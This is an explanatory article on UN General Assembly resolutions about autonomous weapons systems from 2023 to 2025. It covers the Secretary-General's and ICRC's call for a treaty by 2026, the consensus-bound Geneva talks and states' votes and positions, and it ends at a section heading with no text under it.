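# UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and the call for a treaty by 2026

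## The 2023 call for a treaty by 2026 and the talks it was meant to speed up

Autonomous weapons systems are weapons that, once activated, use sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human action. On 5 October 2023, António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), and Mirjana Spoljaric, head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked governments to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026. Diplomats in Geneva had discussed the subject since 2014 under a weapons convention whose parties decide by consensus, but they had never begun negotiating a treaty. Within three months of the appeal, the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote, adopted resolution 78/241 on the subject. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the Geneva talks ended in November 2026 without a treaty, but with an agreement to spend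 two more years on proposals that may or may not become binding.

### The appeal and its date

The appeal came from the UN's highest official and the head of the ICRC, which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of the law of war. The full text, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, asks for a ban on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on the others. It raises the fear that governments may go to war more readily if they believe that machines will spare their soldiers and nearby civilians. Robotics and AI were becoming easier to obtain, and reports of testing and use were increasing. Guterres and Spoljaric also argued on moral grounds that machines should not target human beings on their own, however well the weapons work. Their strongest criticism was of weapons controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable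 software which writes itself". That description is loose, since developers can stop a trained model from changing before an army fields it. However, it is still hard to predict how the model will react to a scene unlike those in its training data.

Guterres and Spoljaric wanted leaders to open talks on a legally binding instrument, which can be a treaty or a protocol to an existing one, and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". The deadline applied only to the negotiations, so a text agreed in 2026 would have met the request even if it bound no state for several years. A treaty enters into force only after enough states ratify it. The convention behind the Geneva talks, for example, dates from October 1980 and entered into force in 1983.

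As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, Guterres first proposed the 2026 deadline in July 2023, in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a UN policy brief on peace and security. The brief and the October call both state, in almost the same words, that international law should prohibit machines with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement", but they define the ban differently. The July recommendation covered lethal autonomous weapons that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", the law of armed conflict. Read literally, that is a narrow ban, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful. The October call instead based the ban on whether a weapon's effects are predictable, dropped the word "lethal", and replaced the brief's general request to "regulate all other types" with a list of limits.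 Neither text named a forum for the negotiations, and states later disagreed over which one to use.

### The missing decision

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Some weapons with autonomous functions are decades old. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), includes land mines among them because they go off without an operator. The definition in the ICRC's May 2021 position is useful because it describes how the weapons work. After a person activates or launches the weapon, its sensors take in the surroundings, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing to attack.

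A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to hit. A crew might load one with the outline and heat pattern of one type of tank and send it to circle for two hours over an area ten kilometres square. If its camera registers a match after seventy minutes, it dives. The crew has chosen the profile, the area and the time limit, but nobody has chosen that tank or checked whether it is really a tractor with a warm engine, whether its crew are climbing out to surrender, or whether a bus has just stopped beside it. With a remotely piloted drone, someone watching the video can make those checks before firing. With the autonomous weapon, no human decides to attack this object, in this place, at this moment. International humanitarian law depends on such judgements because it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to hold back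 when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain.

The same mechanism could serve a weapon that disables vehicles without killing anyone, which is why delegations disagreed over the word "lethal". According to Bruun's account of the 2021 talks, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping it. Most delegations wanted to drop it, and some argued that a non-lethal weapon can also break the law.

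### Banning some, limiting the rest

The usual name for the approach that Guterres and Spoljaric took is "two-tier": prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the others. The ICRC had worked it out in its 2021 position. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, chiefly because such weapons strike indiscriminately. It would also ban any autonomous weapon that targets people. For the rest it proposed a combination of limits:

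- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can still exercise judgement about a particular attack;
- on the situation, for example only where no civilians are present;
- on the link between operator and weapon, so that a person can supervise it, step in and switch it off in time.

These rules would still allow the anti-tank munition, but with tighter restrictions. Its target profile could include tanks, which are military by nature, but the limit on targets would rule out lorries, which become military targets only when an army uses them. Its search might be cut from two hours over a hundred square kilometres to twenty minutes over open country that civilians have left, with an operator able to call off the dive. The same aircraft would be illegal in all circumstances if it carried a profile of the human body.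 The ICRC (2026) later said its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

Support for two tiers grew in 2021, but delegations disagreed about what belonged in each. A proposal inspired by France and Germany would have banned "fully" autonomous weapons and regulated "partially" autonomous ones, but several delegations doubted that anyone could distinguish the two in practice. By Bruun's account, consensus seemed to be forming that rules should depend on how a force uses a weapon, not on the weapon's degree of autonomy, and that states should prohibit weapons they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. Delegations were divided over the ICRC's stricter ideas, which would have changed military practice most. Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines wanted autonomous weapons to target only military objects, not people, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued that such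 limits were not legally feasible.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia opposed new rules altogether. It held that existing humanitarian law already deals with the problem and would accept at most a non-binding manual or compendium. The United States promoted a voluntary code of conduct. Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom also warned, to varying degrees, against regulating too early. France, Japan, Russia and the United States pointed out that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines may be lawful and may even improve compliance. States wary of new rules also argued that if autonomous weapons hit more accurately and keep soldiers out of danger, banning them would mean more deaths. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, has cautioned against sorting states into two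 camps on this basis, since governments' internal deliberations are more nuanced than their statements in the multilateral debate.

Guterres and Spoljaric conceded much of this in the joint call. They acknowledged that humanitarian law prohibits certain weapons and restricts the use of all others, and that states and individuals remain accountable for violations. But they argued that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views of how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons. In an advocacy paper of August 2026, the ICRC repeated that existing law "does not provide all the answers" and added that clear rules would save developers from costly redesigns.

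The Geneva record supports the ICRC on the facts. Austria and Brazil argued in 2021 that humanitarian law requires value judgements that nobody may delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States read the same law and found no such requirement. They disagree about the decision that is missing in the case of the loitering munition, so the law is unsettled on the point that matters. A treaty might not settle the question, because a state that prefers the permissive reading could decline to join. The ban on targeting people also needs a separate defence. Soldiers who are fighting are lawful targets, so a rule against attacking them with autonomous weapons would be new law, not a clarification. The ICRC bases that ban partly on the protection of civilians and of soldiers who are out of the fight, and partly on ethics. Whether existing law is adequate or vague does not determine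 whether the ethical argument is right.

### Ten years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties. Its main text is a framework with hardly any rules on weapons. The prohibitions are in separate protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists five, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Campaigners like the laser protocol as a precedent because states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them. A sixth protocol could deal with autonomous weapons in the same way.

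The obstacle is the practice of consensus, under which a decision passes only if no party objects. This was part of the appeal when governments chose where to discuss autonomous weapons. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, observes that consensus was clearly important to them, since it lets a single state block a mandate, the decision that sets a group's task and timetable. A majority can start a negotiation another way. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference follows if more than half of the parties agree, which means at least 65, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The talks on autonomous weapons were instead held under mandates, all of which the parties adopted by consensus.

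The talks began after Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on autonomous weapons in 2013. According to the UNODA timeline, informal meetings of experts followed in each of the next three years, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The group is "open-ended", which, as SIPRI explains, means that every party may take part and that other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend.

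The group's main early product was a list of guiding principles, ten in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, which the parties then adopted. They include statements that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, and that compliance with the law requires some interaction between human and machine. The principles do not specify the type or degree of that interaction. They were meant to guide the group's own work, but Article 36 (2019), a British advocacy group, noted with suspicion that France and Germany were already presenting them to the world under the heading of a "political declaration".

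In 2021 the group met for 20 days, more than in any earlier year, under the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve. He tried to go further by proposing a political declaration, followed by work under a new mandate. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), his draft would have had the group "negotiate an instrument" from 2022. The United States objected that the word "instrument" suggested a treaty, and Russia wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged. On the last day, the substance was cut from the report. Stop Killer Robots blamed the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, while Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia in particular as the obstacle. A week later the convention's Review Conference, which meets about every five years, told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible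 measures". It gave the group ten days in 2022, though most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, complained in a joint statement that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". Brazil, Chile and Mexico went further and said openly that they would consider working outside the convention (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

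So when Guterres and Spoljaric made their appeal, the group had no authority to negotiate. The parties met again six weeks later. The UN's *Final report* (2023) of that meeting records that they could not reach consensus even on confirming their rules of procedure, but they did agree on a stronger mandate. The group was now to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, preferably finishing before the end of 2025. The mandate restored the word "instrument", with a qualification that met the American objection from 2021. The timetable matched the Secretary-General's, but he had asked for a finished treaty, and the group was only to formulate elements of an instrument that might not be a treaty. It had ten days a year for this work, and any party could still refuse the result.

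### What a General Assembly resolution can do

The General Assembly offered a way around the veto. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote, a resolution passes by majority, and abstentions do not count against it. However, a resolution on disarmament is only a recommendation and does not bind any state, even those that vote for it. The Assembly can still request a report from the Secretary-General, convene meetings in New York, or open treaty negotiations and set their rules, including a rule that the negotiators decide by vote. Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons obtained their treaty this way. A treaty negotiated under such a mandate binds only the states that join it, so a state that cannot block the negotiations can still refuse to join.

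Members vote on each draft resolution twice. The Assembly divides its agenda among six main committees, and disarmament goes to the First Committee, where every member has a seat. Sponsors circulate a draft there in October, negotiate the wording, and bring it to a vote around the beginning of November. That vote is only a recommendation. The draft becomes a resolution when the full Assembly, the plenary, adopts it, usually in December. If the draft would cost money, the budget committee reviews the cost before the plenary vote. The same members can vote both times, but the totals seldom match exactly, because some delegations miss one of the votes and a few governments change their position between them.

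## The first resolution, the Vienna conference and the Secretary-General's report, 2023 to 2024

Austria was already preparing a resolution when Guterres and Spoljaric issued their joint call. Delegations discussed it in Geneva on 20 September 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots (2023), Austria's ambassador, Schweitzer, argued that technology was advancing faster than the international talks and that a resolution would give the talks new impetus. Austria submitted a draft in New York in October. The UN General Assembly's catalogue lists 26 other original sponsors, among them Germany, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The Assembly had never adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons. The draft's wording was mild enough that several governments opposed to treaty negotiations voted for it.

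### The text of resolution 78/241

A UN resolution opens with a preamble that gives the reasons for acting and ends with numbered operative paragraphs that contain the decisions and requests. Resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), has nine paragraphs of preamble and four operative ones.

The Assembly begins by affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. As a concession to states that see military benefits, it then says that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". After a general paragraph on concerns about military AI, it names the dangers of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons, including to armed groups. Next it welcomes the "ongoing and valuable work"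 of the GGE and its "significant progress", which is a generous description of the group's record. The rest of the preamble acknowledges a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology, a series of conferences that governments hosted in 2023, the contributions of the ICRC, campaigners, academics and industry, and Guterres's *New Agenda for Peace*.

In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly stresses the urgent need to address these concerns, "in particular through" the GGE. In the second, it asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views and submit a substantive report to the next session, with those views annexed. The third extends the request for views to international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. In the fourth, the Assembly puts an item called "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on its 2024 agenda, which gave states an established place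 to propose further action.

The text does not define an autonomous weapon, and it switches between "autonomous weapons systems" and the narrower "lethal autonomous weapons systems" without explaining the difference. It does not prohibit or restrict anything, and it does not mention a treaty on these weapons, the year 2026 or the joint call. Human control, the central idea in most treaty proposals, appears only as "the role of humans in the use of force". A government could vote for every paragraph and still oppose treaty negotiations, as the United States did.

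### Two votes, seven weeks apart

The First Committee voted on 1 November 2023. Any delegation may ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, and delegations asked for eleven such votes, according to the UN press release *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). No delegation challenged the paragraph on protecting civilians or the one praising the GGE.

| Part of the draft | For | Against | Abstaining |
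|---|---|---|---|
| International law, including human rights law, applies | 148 | 1 | 12 |
| Risks to stability, arms race, proliferation | 149 | 1 | 13 |
| Reference to the Human Rights Council resolution | 148 | 5 | 8 |
| Urgent need to act, in particular through the GGE | 154 | 0 | 12 |
| Report by the Secretary-General | 150 | 0 | 16 |
| Views of civil society, scientists and industry | 152 | 3 | 9 |
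| Agenda item for 2024 | 154 | 3 | 9 |
| Whole resolution | 164 | 5 | 8 |

India cast the only votes against the paragraphs on international law and on stability. Russia abstained on the request for a report but voted against inviting outside views and against the agenda item. South Africa supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the request for a report, because of the report's cost and because the CCW's parties had already given their views in Geneva.

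The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The United States, Britain, France and Japan voted in favour. Human Rights Watch noted that China, India, Iran, Israel and Turkey, which all withheld support, were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons.

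Support had fallen by twelve votes since November, mostly because of absences. According to the UN General Assembly's roll call, 26 members did not vote on the last Friday before Christmas, and 13 of them had voted yes in the committee. Most of the 13 were small or poor countries such as Belize, Guinea, Malawi and Samoa, and one, Sierra Leone, was an original sponsor. Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention, while Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had missed the committee vote, now voted yes. Niger moved from no to abstention.

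### The explanations of vote

The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) is the verbatim record of delegations explaining their votes. Russia argued that the draft was meant to undermine the GGE and move the subject to the UN. It considered the GGE the only suitable forum because the states developing these weapons took part and the group balanced humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Russia also complained that the sponsors dwelt on the risks of autonomous weapons and ignored the benefits, arguing that the weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. It repeated its opposition to any binding instrument and rejected a moratorium.

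India's objections were narrower. It wanted the GGE to settle definitions first, with the emphasis on "lethal", and saw no agreement on concepts such as regional stability. It also said a parallel process would duplicate effort. China also objected to the forum and to the loose use of "lethal", but it said it would support negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", after states had agreed on what such weapons are. Israel considered humanitarian law sufficient. Turkey said a treaty without an agreed definition would be open to abuse, and preferred to start with a code of conduct.

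Many governments that voted yes also preferred Geneva. The United States supported the resolution because a report might help the GGE, but rejected a parallel process and said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. Australia took almost the same position. South Korea warned against "an arbitrary deadline", although the draft set none. Poland was satisfied because the text tied the subject to the GGE. The 164 votes in the committee therefore do not show that 164 governments supported a treaty, or even discussing one in New York.

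By custom the main sponsor of a draft does not explain its vote, so Austria did not answer its critics at the meeting. As Turkey acknowledged, however, the sponsors had already made a concession by amending the draft to emphasise the CCW's role. Other supporters argued for involving the Assembly. Indonesia and Pakistan pointed out that the resolution would bring in states outside the CCW. Brazil, which had chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, thought the group might benefit from "fresher views". Egypt blamed the lack of results in Geneva on states that believed they could keep absolute dominance in these technologies.

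The resolution's wording gave little support to Russia's charge, since it created no negotiating body and directed states to the GGE. The charge was more accurate as a prediction, because the report and the agenda item gave supporters of a treaty a foothold in New York, and a year later they obtained consultations there through resolution 79/62.

### Humanity at the Crossroads

While governments were preparing their views for the Secretary-General, Austria held a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024 called "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation". More than 1,000 people attended, and 144 states were represented. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported speeches by the foreign ministers of Albania, Austria, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, and a message from Pope Francis. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the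 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) also lists Spoljaric and a keynote by Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk.

The opening panel considered whether people were losing control of these weapons. The organisers' outline, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), lists later panels on the reduction of people to sensor data, bias in algorithms, and lessons from civilian AI. The Dutch diplomat who chaired the GGE told the conference he hoped that such meetings would give the Geneva talks a further push (Government of the Netherlands, *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*).

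Alexander Schallenberg, Austria's foreign minister, chaired the conference and issued its summary. He called the present "our generation's 'Oppenheimer Moment'", after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later argued for international control of atomic energy. Schallenberg argued that rivalry between states was pushing a scientific breakthrough in a dangerous direction, that time for preventive rules was running out, and that bad relations between governments did not excuse them from acting. The analogy supports urgency but gives little reason for confidence, since the early plans for international control of atomic energy failed. It also assumes that regulation can still come before the weapons, which the United States disputes because armed forces have used weapons that select and engage targets for decades.

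Schallenberg stated that the summary was his alone and did not prejudice any state's position. It reported "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach and ended with a commitment to work urgently for "an international legal instrument". Austria invited states to associate themselves with it, and 20 had done so by the time the UN compiled its report. They included Austria, Belgium, Hungary, Ireland and Kazakhstan, but no major military power. Seventeen of the resolution's 27 original sponsors, including Germany, Mexico and the Philippines, had not yet joined. They had had less than four weeks to decide, so the low number may partly reflect slow decision-making in ministries.

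### The Secretary-General's report

UNODA wrote to all states on 1 February 2024. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), document A/79/88, reproduces the replies that arrived by 25 May. Only fifteen of its 179 pages contain the summary of states' views and Guterres's conclusions, and most of the rest are replies. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, count replies from 73 states and 33 civil society organisations.

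Forty-three states, including Palestine, sent individual replies. Most of the others appear only through joint papers, such as a 2023 communiqué by 22 Ibero-American governments or the Vienna summary. Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone sent the only individual replies from Africa. India and Russia, which had voted against the resolution, replied, as did China and Israel, which had abstained. Madagascar, which had also abstained, joined the Vienna summary. The annex has separate headings for the ICRC and civil society but none for industry or the scientific community, although the Assembly had invited both.

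States agreed that international law applies in full to these weapons and that people, not machines, remain accountable for their effects. Many stressed human control over the use of force, and many supported a two-tier approach that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. States agreed less on the details.

The dispute over definitions went beyond the word "lethal". Some states wanted to exclude existing air and missile defences, arguing that these are defensive and follow deterministic rules. Others thought negotiations could begin without an exact definition. Palestine pointed out that under the usual phrase "without human intervention", a manufacturer could claim a weapon is not autonomous if an operator presses a key before each strike, even without considering the target. It proposed disregarding such "nominal human input". Otherwise, a treaty could exempt many weapons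 whose operators merely confirm what the software has chosen.

States listed requirements for human control that were much like the ICRC's limits, and added that a person should be able to change the weapon's mission. But they disagreed over whether "meaningful human control" was a useful legal standard. Several called for negotiations on a binding instrument, while several others found existing humanitarian law sufficient. Some wanted a shared understanding of that law first. Many considered the GGE the appropriate forum, and several valued the Assembly for its inclusive membership.

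Guterres went further than the states had. He observed "widespread recognition" that human control is essential and a strong sense that time was running out, so he renewed his call for a treaty by 2026. He described the autonomous targeting of people as "a moral line that must not be crossed", but he still proposed only the narrow ban he had put forward in July 2023. That ban could leave out a weapon that attacks enemy soldiers lawfully and under some human oversight, even if the weapon crossed his moral line.

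Guterres was cautious about the forum. He urged the CCW's parties to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible, encouraged the Assembly to continue its discussions, and suggested that states could hold informal consultations. Human Rights Watch responded on 26 August that states would need a new forum to meet the deadline, a claim he had not made. According to a United Nations summary of the GGE's 2024 discussions, many delegations welcomed his report, and there was wide support for the group's central role.

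### Austria, the United States and Russia

The national replies differed widely in how they would treat the loitering munition that searches for tanks. Austria's definition is close to the ICRC's, so it covers the munition. Austria would permit the weapon only with meaningful human control. Operators would have to understand it, assess the place where they use it, and accept limits on time, area, number of strikes and types of target. Like the ICRC, Austria would prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects, but its ban on targeting people covers only weapons that do so "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". That wording leaves room to argue that some autonomous attacks on people do not violate dignity. Austria called 2026 an appropriate date and reported that its parliament had passed an all-party motion in favour of a treaty.

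The United States would also count the munition as autonomous but sees nothing new in a weapon that selects its own target. It cited the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and missiles that home in after launch, and argued that greater precision serves the purpose of humanitarian law. In its view, operators may rely on the munition if they do so in good faith, on the information available and with due diligence. The United States does not use the term "meaningful human control". It prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the situation, and it expects machines to take over more functions as they improve. It nevertheless said that the draft articles it had submitted with six allies followed the two-tier approach. The first tier in those articles consists of weapons that nobody can use lawfully, so states can agree on two tiers and still disagree completely about adding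 new prohibitions.

Russia's definition might not cover the munition, because it includes only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition" that operate without any operator involvement. Russia found no convincing grounds for new restrictions and considered even rules of conduct premature. It accepted that people should have control over these weapons, and the means it suggested closely resemble the ICRC's limits, including the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. But it rejected any common standard and would leave the choice of controls to each state. Russia and Austria therefore disagree partly about what these weapons are and partly about who decides how to control them.

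Britain took a position between them. It accepted that human involvement must produce meaningful human control, but proposed an authoritative statement on existing law and best practice instead of a treaty. A state's support for human control therefore does not show that it supports binding rules.

### How much support for a treaty?

The replies are good evidence of what particular governments wanted and why, and they record those positions in the governments' own words, which diplomats can cite later. They are much weaker evidence of how many states supported a treaty. In the summary, Guterres used phrases such as "many States" and "several States" without giving numbers. He used "several" both for states that wanted negotiations and for states that thought existing law sufficient, so a reader cannot tell which group was larger.

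The replies also did not come from a representative sample. The total of 73 leaves out some 120 UN members, which may have opposed a treaty, been indifferent or lacked the staff to write a reply. Human Rights Watch said in January 2024 that more than 100 countries favoured a treaty, but this figure could not be checked against the report because fewer than 100 states had contributed.

A count of states' positions based on joint papers can also miss individual qualifications. Argentina belonged to the Ibero-American group whose March 2023 communiqué called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. In its own reply of May 2024, Argentina recalled the draft protocol it had proposed with other states, but added that regulation should also include political declarations and codes of conduct.

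Supporters of a treaty also differed over where to negotiate it. Argentina considered the CCW the appropriate forum, and Pakistan had told the First Committee that it wanted a new CCW protocol, subject to consensus. Guterres recorded the suggestion that the General Assembly might open treaty negotiations itself, but did not indicate how many had expressed that view.

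## The second and third resolutions and the dispute over where to negotiate, 2024 to 2025

In autumn 2024 Austria followed up the Secretary-General's report with a second draft resolution, which asked for talks in New York. Twenty-six states co-sponsored it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Germany, an original sponsor of the first resolution, was not among them. The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. On 2 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

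### Resolution 79/62

The Assembly's main decision was to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. They were open to all UN members and observer states, international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies. Delegations would discuss the Secretary-General's report without negotiating a text. The talks had to help the GGE fulfil its mandate, and they could take up matters that the group had not yet discussed in detail.

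The Assembly asked the GGE to finish its work preferably by the end of 2025, a date already in the group's mandate, but set no deadline for a treaty. It also noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument, though in UN drafting, noting a call does not mean endorsing it.

Campaigners had wanted the Assembly to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that it did not because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed the idea. Minor (2024), in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, attributed the two-day limit to a concerted push by governments that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva. Both accounts come from advocates of a treaty, but Austria was also dissatisfied. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, reported that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian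 foreign ministry's director of disarmament, regretted the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on regulation.

The United States has no veto in the Assembly, and the sponsors had more votes than they needed. They probably gave way because they wanted the military powers' support, or at least to avoid a quarrel that would carry over into the GGE. The New York talks also had less support than the final vote suggests. By Reaching Critical Will's tally, the paragraph creating them passed the plenary by 134 votes to 3, with 21 abstentions, the fewest votes in favour of any paragraph put to a separate vote. A mandate to negotiate would presumably have received fewer still.

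Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) accuses the sponsors of using inclusiveness as a pretext for a parallel track, even though states outside the CCW could already attend the GGE. Russia also rejected "artificial deadlines" and denied that ethics and human rights law alone could justify restricting a weapon.

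India moved from opposition to abstention. The other abstainers were China, Estonia, Fiji, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and Ukraine. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states had neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 resolution. Ukraine was fighting a Russian invasion, and the other five border Russia or Ukraine. Minor suggested that concern about war and a wish to keep military options open might explain some of the abstentions. The choice of forum may also have mattered. In 2025, the war was still going on but the sponsors proposed no new talks in New York, and Ukraine, Romania and the Baltic states did not abstain.

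### The New York consultations of May 2025

At least 96 states took part in the consultations on 12 and 13 May, about half the UN's membership and fewer than the CCW's 128 parties. Guterres and Spoljaric sent recorded messages repeating their request for a treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*. The Dutch chair of the GGE briefed delegations on the Geneva talks, and expert panels then introduced legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions.

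The GGE had concentrated on humanitarian law and human control. Humanitarian law governs armed conflict, so it does not cover most uses of weapons by police or border guards. This matters for autonomous weapons designed to target people. On a battlefield, one question is whether such a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. A police force using it on a crowd would have no enemy combatants to attack, and human rights law allows officers to kill only when they must to protect life. Campaigners at the meeting pointed out that police forces and other agencies already use some of the component technologies, such as remote biometric surveillance and predictive software. They also warned of bias in algorithms and gaps in legal accountability. The subject of accountability brought in international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes.

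Many states, particularly from the Global South, were more concerned that autonomous weapons would spread quickly, including to armed groups, and make it easier to start a conflict. A treaty that regulated only the conduct of hostilities, and not transfers, would not address proliferation.

Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) reports that most participating states and campaign groups strongly supported a binding instrument. Several participants wanted an outright ban on weapons that can target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. Reaching Critical Will campaigns for a treaty. States that favoured one also had more reason to attend, so the balance of opinion at the consultations is weak evidence of what the whole UN membership thinks.

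Australia spoke for 21 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). In November, 14 of the 21 and Turkey declared that any future negotiations must take place within the CCW and not prejudge the outcome.

Austria (2025) described the meeting as a bridge between the Assembly and Geneva, and suggested that states outside the CCW might join it or attend as observers. Russia later told the First Committee that the consultations had consisted of a limited number of states repeating well-known positions (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025, an automatic transcript). The low attendance partly supports that complaint. But the meeting was also meant to inform delegations that do not attend the GGE, which makes the repetition less of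 a fault.

Stop Killer Robots asked for another round of talks in New York and a resolution setting the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026, but got neither.

### Resolution 80/57

The Assembly adopted its third resolution, 80/57, on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The sponsors had dropped or softened several parts of the 2024 text, but they added a phrase about negotiations that caused more dispute than anything they had removed.

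| Subject | Resolution 79/62 (2024) | Resolution 80/57 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | UN Charter, humanitarian law, human rights law, international criminal law | The same list without international criminal law |
| Risks | To "global security and regional and international stability" | To "international peace and security" |
| Secretary-General's calls | To "urgently conclude" negotiations | To "commence" negotiations |
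| Talks in New York | Two days of consultations in 2025 | No new consultations; states "encouraged" to hold further exchanges |
| Request to the CCW | The GGE should finish preferably by the end of 2025 | The parties should work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

The draft that the UN General Assembly circulated in October still contained the reference to international criminal law and the 2024 wording on stability. On 4 November Austria told the First Committee that the two paragraphs contained technical errors from the editing stage. The committee postponed its vote to 6 November, when the secretariat read out the corrections, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025). Deleting the reference to international criminal law has little legal effect. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies, "including" the branches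 it listed, so the list is not exhaustive, and a commander who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon can still be prosecuted. Politically, however, the sponsors gave up an explicit reference to a subject that the New York consultations had just taken up.

The new wording on risks may have helped win over India, which had objected in 2023 to the concept of regional stability. India (2025) voted for the resolution and thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns. It still regarded the CCW as the appropriate forum, and it abstained on the paragraph about applicable law because that paragraph mentioned human rights.

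The change from "conclude" to "commence" was realistic, since states had not begun to negotiate and had 13 months left before the end of 2026. But it left out part of what Guterres had asked for, most recently in his message to the May consultations. The sponsors added his remark that the work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction", which gave governments that preferred Geneva a quotation they could cite.

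With no new consultations, the Assembly had no meeting of its own on autonomous weapons planned for 2026 beyond its regular autumn session. On the same day, it did arrange informal exchanges in 2026 on the wider military use of AI, but in Geneva.

The new phrase was "with a view to future negotiations". The GGE's mandate did not specify what should happen to the elements once the group had formulated them, but the Assembly was now asking the CCW's parties to treat negotiations as the next step. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the plenary vote on that paragraph as 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions.

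Russia called the phrase an attempt to revise the group's mandate. Israel, which moved from abstention to opposition, said it implied that the GGE's work would lead to discussions on a legal framework. The phrase does not imply this, because states can also negotiate a political declaration. But Israel's suspicion is understandable, because the same resolution's preamble notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument.

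### The United States changes its vote

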